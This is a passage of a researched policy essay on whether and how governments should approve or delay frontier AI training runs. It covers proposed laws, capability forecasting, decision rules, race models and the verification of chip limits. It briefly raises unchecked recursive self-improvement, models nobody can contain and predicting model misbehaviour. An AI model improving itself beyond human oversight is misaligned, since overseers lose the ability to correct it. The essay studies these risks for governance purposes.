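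An agreement would need a limit that inspectors could measure, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs. The choice of ceiling matters a great deal. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures. A ceiling at the threshold Belfield uses for domestic review would permit runs this many times larger:

10²⁶ / (2 × 10²⁵) = 5

Better algorithms would also let developers build steadily more capable models below the ceiling. Lifland favours limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow the search for such algorithms too. Belfield would enforce international rules by allowing only countries with certified regulation to import advanced chips.

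| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | Evidence | Timing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | An evaluator finds an imminent threat | A federal judge | The evaluator's findings | Report within 72 hours | Presumably the higher courts |
| Amodei's principles | The start of training or internal use | The government | The company's assessment, tests and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research | Left to a future administrative process |
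| Belfield's advance approval | A planned run above a computing threshold | A regulator | A safety case | No deadline | None set out |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints | Each new stage of development | An expert board, by supermajority | A safety case and estimates of risk | No deadline | The board has the final word |
| Lifland's international halt | Research on more capable AI | Governments, by agreement | High confidence that developers can build such AI safely | At once, probably for years | Renegotiation |

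### What counts as self-improvement

A law against recursive self-improvement has to define it, and AI companies already use AI in much of their research. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter data or make calculations on chips more efficient, as they have done for years. At the other is recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI" and thinks companies should not attempt. But between these ends, a model could take over the work one task at a time.

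The waiting period largely avoids this problem because it covers all use of the new model to make later models more capable, from designing a whole experiment to correcting one line of code. When the period ends, the company may use the model for all of this work. Lawmakers would still have to define when a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Otherwise, a company could make many small improvements without starting a waiting period, while Lifland's estimate of the delay assumes that every improvement starts one. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat safety research that happens to make models more capable.

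The SAFE AI Act would instead let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limiting the pace of growth requires a reliable measure of capability, and enforcing oversight requires someone to judge whether the people in charge still understand the work. Both are difficult, but officials could adjust these limits as they learned more, whereas a definition written into the law would be harder to change.

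### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Trent (2026) had made a similar complaint about the September essay in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

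The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better than the plan Sacks was attacking. In that draft, Anthropic proposed very high thresholds for blocking its own products, evaluators it could pay, and a law that would override some state rules. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes.

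The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it has the most capable model to hold back and its rivals could use the time to catch up. A permit for each large run is more likely to protect established companies. They would already have lawyers, safety teams and experience with the regulator, while a newcomer would face the requirements for the first time just as it became a serious competitor. A size threshold exempts small companies from the rules but does not remove this advantage.

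### Whether officials could judge a training plan

A regulator can refuse a training run for good reasons only if it employs people who understand the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the institute concluded that the review would bind them only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to finish on time.

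Without a deadline, an understaffed regulator would delay safe and dangerous projects alike. Lawmakers have to choose between the risk of delaying safe projects and the risk of letting dangerous ones proceed without a finished review. Treating a late review as approval might be reasonable for ordinary products, but it makes less sense for a training run that could produce a model nobody can contain.

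The board may struggle to find experts even with enough money. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI specialists, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She would look for board members at the government's testing centre and at independent research organisations such as METR, but few such people exist and companies want to hire them too. The West German parliament had a similar difficulty with the Kalkar reactor, because the specialists surveyed about the worst accidents had all helped to develop breeder reactors.

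Embedded evaluators would give officials better evidence but would not end disagreements over what it means. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he wants the government to have the power to block training. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### Training in another country

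An American permit would not bind a company that trains its model abroad. Belfield proposes requiring American companies to report large computing jobs that foreign customers run on their machines, and using access to chips to discourage secret training runs. These measures would work best while a few suppliers control the most advanced chips.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. The argument is plausible for a developer that depends on American work, but it weakens as that developer makes more of its own discoveries. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and supports tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it. A country can keep its lead through a wait of 60 or 90 days much more easily than through a halt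 that lasts until someone can write a convincing safety case.

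## Deciding when the danger cannot be measured in advance

Before a training run starts, nobody can test the model it will produce. In a survey of 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, 94 per cent agreed that companies should still assess the risks at that stage, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) report in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. An assessor can experiment on smaller models, extend the trend from earlier models or ask experts for forecasts. These methods predict general progress fairly well, but a decision about danger usually depends on one particular capability.

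### What smaller models reveal

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and its average error is called the loss. The loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (N) and training data (D), following a formula known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became. Developers estimate the constants from small training runs and can then predict the loss of a large run before paying for it.

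Developers cannot tell from a model's low average error which tasks it can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, scores showed no trend, fluctuated, fell as models improved, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. A sudden rise is the most worrying pattern for a dangerous skill, because developers cannot foresee it by testing small models. The pattern also depended on how the experiment was set up. On one test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one team's models but rose and fell in another's. These were ordinary tasks, so the share of dangerous skills that developers could predict may be higher or lower than 39 per cent.

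Poorly tuned experiments explain some of the difficulty of predicting large models from small ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. They found an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could not find a reliable one with 4 or 16. Researchers can therefore learn more from small experiments than many had thought, although small errors still grow when developers extrapolate. The law predicts only loss, however, and the researchers assume that models with the same loss and training data have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

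Some methods do predict a particular ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes one that uses small models to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power will have an ability. That range is too short for a company planning a tenfold increase. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method for predicting when each training run will produce induction heads, internal mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The method relies on an early sign of the mechanism, and it passed a blind test. But the sign appears only once training has begun, and a skill such as breaking into computer networks is far more complex than an induction head.

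Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. Models pretrained with similar computing power can differ greatly after this later training, according to research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a model's misbehavior can be predicted from the data used in this later training. Leading AI models were not good at this by default, but a method designed for the task did significantly better than chance. That might help a developer choose between two datasets, but it is a weak basis for approving a large training run.

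### Trends from one model to the next

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of extrapolating from earlier models' results. The best two had typical errors of about 8 and 10 percentage points on general tests. The team then forecast that by January 2026 AI agents would solve 54 per cent of the problems in a test of software skills with simple tools, and 87 per cent with the best available ones. One existing model already solved about 33 per cent with the team's simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public set. A forecaster therefore has to predict how skilfully people will use a model as well as how good the model will be.

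METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated how much the forecast depended on the choice of past trend:

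| Years used for the trend | Time for the horizon to double | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. By that measure, Cotra's abandoned forecast was more accurate than its replacement. But METR had meanwhile adopted new, harder tasks because the latest models could do most of the old ones, so the figures may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of such problems, concludes that a forecast date means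 little unless the measurements behind it are comparable.

The speed of progress is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. A systematic error in the human working times, however, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, such an error would shift the date when models reach a given level by:

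log₂(2.3) × 3.6 ≈ 4.3 months

This is longer than the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

Test results may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon replace whole research teams, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can try an attack many times and may need only one success.

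A single skill can also improve faster than expected. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks as "a step-change over previous frontier models". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the model was a step up, in a field where performance was already rising rapidly.

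### What forecasters missed

In 2022, 169 subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in prediction contests, forecast a range of technological and global risks. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. Over all questions settled so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the current trend.

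*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, begun in 2021, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress. The experts' forecasts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

By 2026 forecasters expected faster progress than before, but they still underestimated it. In April and May, panels of experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the length of task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described the extent to which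 AI was speeding up AI research as "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

Decision makers cannot solve this by listening only to the most accurate forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how high or low they rated the long-term risk of catastrophe.

### Rules that need different evidence

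An invented example shows how decision rules differ. Suppose a capability has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 300, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing harm worth 1,000. Refusing to build it has a value of zero in both cases.

The expected value rule multiplies each outcome by its probability:

0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 170

The result is positive, so the rule favours building. It requires a probability for every important outcome and a common unit for benefits and harms. The answer changes once the chance of danger exceeds this level:

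300 / (300 + 1,000) ≈ 23%

A small disagreement about probability can therefore change the decision. The average probabilities that superforecasters and specialists gave to the AI results in 2022, 9.7 and 24.6 per cent, are on opposite sides of that threshold. If the two groups disagreed as much about a danger, the decision to build would depend on whose estimate was used.

A government that caps the worst case it will accept does not need to estimate probabilities. If the cap is 500, it refuses any capability that could cause more harm than that, even if the chance of danger is one in a million. The minority on the Kalkar commission made a similar argument because they considered the probability of an accident unknown. A cap suits a technology whose greatest possible harm people can calculate, such as a bomb of known energy. It is much harder to apply to an AI model that people could use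 in ways nobody has thought of.

Governments can also reverse the burden of proof and require the developer to show that the capability is safe. Opponents then do not have to prove a danger that nobody can yet observe, but someone has to decide how much proof of safety is enough. If the standard is a less than 1 per cent chance of danger, the capability in the example fails even though its expected value is positive. If no available evidence could meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban. A ban is acceptable when the benefits are small, as with living mirror bacteria, but it gives up a lot when they are large.

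### The appeal of risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

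Such limits are attractive because they address the harm itself. They let a regulator treat different dangers consistently without requiring particular safety measures, and they make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is tolerable once it has seen the likely profits.

The weakness of this approach is the risk estimate that the regulator compares with the limit. AI has no record of catastrophes comparable to aviation's long record of flights and failures. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then testing models for those capabilities.

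That is sensible once a model exists, but it does not solve the problem before training, when officials can reliably measure only the planned computing power. Koessler and colleagues call this measure "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

### What a year of waiting can teach

The rules above compare building with refusing, but a developer can also wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards irreversible choices if people may learn more later. A developer who builds now can no longer use what is learned later to avoid a mistake, so waiting has an option value even for a developer who does not dislike risk.

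Suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit in the example from 300 to 270. During that year, researchers carry out a study that detects a danger, if there is one, with probability d. It never raises a false alarm. If it finds a danger, nobody builds the capability. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × 270 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 1,000 = 243 − 100(1 − d)

This exceeds 170, the value of building now, only if d is greater than 0.27.

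| Chance that the study detects a danger | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143 | Build now |
| 27% | 170 | Either |
| 80% | 223 | Wait |
| 100% | 243 | Wait |

In this example, waiting without learning anything is worse than building at once, because it gives up some of the benefit and leaves the danger unchanged. A real pause, however, may give people time to prepare, for example by improving security, which would justify waiting even if they learned nothing about the capability.

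The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the chance of danger were 1 per cent and the harm were 1,000, building now would have an expected value of 287, compared with 267 for waiting for a perfect study. If the harm were 100,000, the expected value of building now would fall to −703, and a study would have to detect at least 73 per cent of dangers for building later to be better than refusing. Decision makers who cannot estimate the harm within a factor of 100 may therefore be unable to tell whether waiting is sensible.

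### Building a small version first

Sometimes the best study is a small version of the technology. A developer makes it, examines it and then decides whether to build something larger. Suppose a company wants to use ten times as much computing power as in its last run. A forecasting method that reaches only four times as far cannot cover the whole increase, but the company could first train a model with 2.5 times the computing power and forecast the rest from there:

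2.5 × 4 = 10

Testing a small version first works only if it shares the property that makes the large one dangerous, and if the tests reveal that property. A team that tested the small model with simple tools might see half of what a determined user could get from it.

The small version must also be much less dangerous than the full one. A small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one. But the advisers of 1949 thought nobody could tell from theory whether a hydrogen bomb would work, so finding out would require a full explosion. A single mirror bacterium could multiply, so starting with a few would not limit the harm.

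AI models fall between these cases. A developer can isolate a small model and delete it afterwards, but if thieves copy it, its small size does little to limit its spread. The forecasting method may add to the danger. In the version Charlie Snell and colleagues published in 2024, researchers give small models extra training on the task they want to forecast. To predict a dangerous skill directly, they would have to teach the small models that skill. They could use a harmless related task instead, but the forecast would be less certain.

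Expected value can justify a dangerous trial. Suppose the year's study uses a small version that detects 80 per cent of dangers but causes harm h if the capability is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 223 − 0.1h, which is better than building now as long as h is below 530, more than half the harm of the full version. A cap of 500 would forbid a trial that could cause more harm than that, even though the trial would probably prevent a larger loss if the capability is dangerous.

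### The cost of refusing something safe

The calculation so far assumed a study without false alarms, but real evidence will sometimes condemn a safe capability. Suppose the study detects 80 per cent of dangers and wrongly raises an alarm about 20 per cent of safe capabilities. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × 0.8 × 270 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 174

The advantage over building now has almost disappeared. If the study wrongly condemned a quarter of safe capabilities, building now would be better.

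Most of the refusals would also be mistakes. Out of 100 such capabilities, the study would raise an alarm about 18 safe ones and 8 dangerous ones, so the share of wrong refusals would be:

18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%

Refusing would still be right each time, given what people knew. Building all 26 would bring benefits of 4,860 (18 × 270) and harm of 8,000 (8 × 1,000). But even a regulator who followed this policy correctly would stop more than two safe projects for every dangerous one, and the companies involved would have good reason to complain.

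These losses are easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits of a capability that was never built. The lost benefits may include safety, since a model that can find software flaws helps attackers but can also help defenders find and repair them first. But forecasts of benefits can be as wrong as forecasts of danger. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

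A mistaken refusal does much less harm if someone corrects it soon. In the example, refusing a safe capability loses 30 if the refusal lasts one year and 300 if it is permanent. A moratorium should therefore have a review date and a plan for gathering evidence in the meantime. NIH could relax its gene-splicing rules because researchers had continued the safer experiments. If a moratorium stops the research that could show a capability to be safe, the review will have little new evidence.

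## Deciding when a rival may go ahead

In the invented example, a developer who waits a year for a perfect study does better than one who builds at once, by 243 to 170. That comparison assumed that nobody else would build the capability during the year. Suppose instead that a rival does so with probability r. The rival's version has the same 10 per cent chance of danger and the same harm of 1,000. If the capability is safe, the developer who waited still gets half of the original benefit, or 150. When the rival builds, the outcome is worth:

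0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35

The value of waiting is then:

243(1 − r) + 35r = 243 − 208r

This exceeds 170 only if r is below about 0.35.

The calculation assumes that the rival ignores the study, and that a developer who builds first keeps the whole benefit and faces no further danger from the rival. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if r is below |
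|---|---|
| No change | 35% |
| The study misses a fifth of dangers | 28% |
| The rival leaves no benefit at all | 21% |
| The rival leaves the full benefit of 300 | 100% |
| The rival runs the same study and builds only if the capability is safe | 68% |
| The harm is 10,000 | 88% |
| The harm is 100,000 | 99% |

The size of the harm matters most, because people may be unable to estimate it within a factor of 100. If the harm were only 270, waiting would be no better than building, even without a rival. If it were 100,000, waiting would be better unless the rival was almost certain to build. Fear of a rival is a weaker reason to hurry when the technology could do enormous damage. But if the rival is certain to build, the danger is the same whether or not the developer builds, and building can gain the developer only a larger share of the benefit.

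### A race between teams

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each side may take fewer precautions because it expects the other to do the same. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

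A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In the example, the rival's success leaves half the benefit, so e is 0.5. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

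se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then counts for more than skipping precautions.

If teams know their own capabilities, the weaker ones take greater risks to make up for their weakness. If they know everyone's, the most capable team always wins, but its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

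| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against more opponents.

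Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, even though their finding that knowledge is dangerous seems to count against inspections. The ignorant teams in their model also know the odds accurately, unlike Strauss, who overestimated Soviet progress in 1949. The model covers a single race with one winner and does not let teams agree to stop. It is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous than for estimating the risk of a real one.

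### Whether a pause would favour careless developers

Opponents of a pause argue that careful developers would respect it while careless ones took the lead. In the example, suppose the capability has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous in the rival's hands and a 10 per cent chance in the careful developer's. Waiting is then better only if r is below 23 per cent, rather than 35 per cent. If the harm is 100,000, the limit falls from 99 to 50 per cent. The argument is therefore a serious one if the leading developer is much more careful than its rivals.

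The argument for building first also assumes that doing so would stop the careless rival, but a finished model does not prevent anyone from training another. It may even help rivals, who can imitate or steal it. Competition can also make the careful developer less careful. In the race model, a developer with a small lead takes few precautions, so a company that joins the race to make it safer may have to give up much of its caution to win.

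Every developer can also make this argument about the others. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because he believes it would happen without him (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If several developers reason this way, their expectations help create the race they fear. They may also overrate their rivals, as American officials did with Concorde.

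A unilateral pause would still have limited effect. Scher and colleagues, who want AI development to halt, estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might last a couple of years before another developer caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

### When only the most optimistic developer has to be wrong

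Developers can make a collective mistake even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good, each of whom can carry out a project alone. If the project is harmful and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

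1 − (1 − p)^N

For five developers who each have a 10 per cent chance of error:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If five developers each judge correctly nine times out of ten, a harmful project still goes ahead about four times out of ten, because one developer's mistake is enough. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. The project would go ahead less often if the developers relied on the same tests and experts, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always agreed, it would go ahead one time in ten.

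A majority vote would help much more, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may exclude people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this bias.

Developers who cannot communicate can instead require stronger evidence before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational agents largely avoid the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational people could adjust for it, but doubt that real people can make the necessary calculations.

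They also concede that many valuable advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The historical record may mislead, since people remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. It is also a poor guide to technologies whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

By the same arithmetic, each added veto makes it more likely that a safe project will be wrongly blocked. If any of three reviewers can veto a training run, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, they will block about 27 per cent of safe runs. An international agreement that needs every major power's consent can likewise be blocked by one government's mistake.

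### Refusals in the presence of a rival

Fear of a rival has overcome individual restraint before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

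Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible examples of restraint, in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

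In a comment on this work, Gietelink Oldenziel asked how many of these technologies people had dropped for technical, economic or military reasons. Maas had suggested that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel thought poor batteries were a far more plausible cause, and noted that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

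The objection weakens much of the list. Maas attributes the American decision not to pursue several space-based missile defences to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments, but limited budgets and the end of the Cold War are at least as plausible. He acknowledges that some technologies seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that only a few cases appear to reflect genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He also argues that unbuilt technologies are easy to forget, so restraint may be more common than people think. His list cannot show how common it is, because it omits comparable technologies that people built.

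The nuclear programmes are the best evidence that countries can refuse a powerful weapon while others have it. The countries that refused knew the bomb worked, so doubts about feasibility explain less of their restraint. But some of them, such as South Korea, had American protection, which made refusal less dangerous. Maas expects restraint to be harder with AI. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to produce anything profitable, when one institution controlled its development or when the public disliked it.

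### Pledges, standards and leads

A developer can promise to hold back as long as its rivals do, as Fermi and Rabi proposed for the hydrogen bomb. If such a pledge reduced r from 50 to 20 per cent in the example, the value of waiting would rise from 139 to 201, making it the better choice. But each side has to discover a breach in time to respond, and a training run produces no signal like that of a test explosion. AI companies' competitor clauses are conditional too, but they let a company lower its safeguards when a rival does.

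Shared standards address the pressure to cut corners. If every team in the race model had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk of disaster could not exceed 10 per cent. The teams would all give up about the same amount of speed, so the most capable would still win. But a team that ignored the standard and took no precautions would gain 0.9 on the others, which is almost half the range of capability when μ is 2. The standard therefore has to cover every developer with a realistic chance of winning.

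A leader that slows down only while it is ahead needs no agreement with its rivals. It uses some of its lead for testing and security. If the American lead over China is about six months, one 90-day wait, the longest Amodei suggests at first, would use roughly half of it. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, and a theft could eliminate its lead overnight. This approach can provide time for a specific precaution, but not for years of research into making AI safe.

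### Finding hidden chips

A long halt would need an agreement that each side could verify. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would cover a run one-twentieth the size of GPT-4's. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The halt might last decades, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up America's lead and some useful capabilities.

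Inspectors would have to monitor known chips, follow new ones from the factory and find any hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. New chips are easier to follow because a few companies dominate their production. If inspectors cannot verify what a known data centre is doing, they can cut off its power.

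The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings.

The table shows how long a hidden site would need to complete a banned run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

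| Hidden H100s | What an observer might notice | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |
| 16 | Little or nothing | 5 years | 495 years |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations, like Belfield's threshold for domestic review, would mainly require inspectors to find large sites. A single container of chips could be enough to break Scher and colleagues' stricter limit, so they want to monitor very small groups of chips. As algorithms improve, a limit that is easy to enforce will allow increasingly dangerous models.

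Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that observers can usually find sites with 10,000 chips, but they base this on a single public analysis. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government concealed it.

### Checking what known chips do

For data centres that inspectors already know about, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between the whole data centre and the outside world. The two sides would not need a processor that both trust, which matters if each suspects the other of tampering with the equipment. The record would be raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to work out whether it was allowed.

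*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automated classifiers to look for banned research in the prompts and answers of AI models. This would be intrusive, and it could not detect researchers who developed better algorithms in a secret data centre.

Inspectors could check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as new and unintrusive, whereas on-site inspections are established but invasive. It suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement might need.

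Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent in some ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both nuclear material and advanced chips are expensive, countable and produced by few suppliers. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with passive sensors.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have announced no limit on training. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, in talks that did not cover chip export controls. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*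 (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said the November dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. Such assessments would come after the decision about whether to train the models. A week after his speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

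Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

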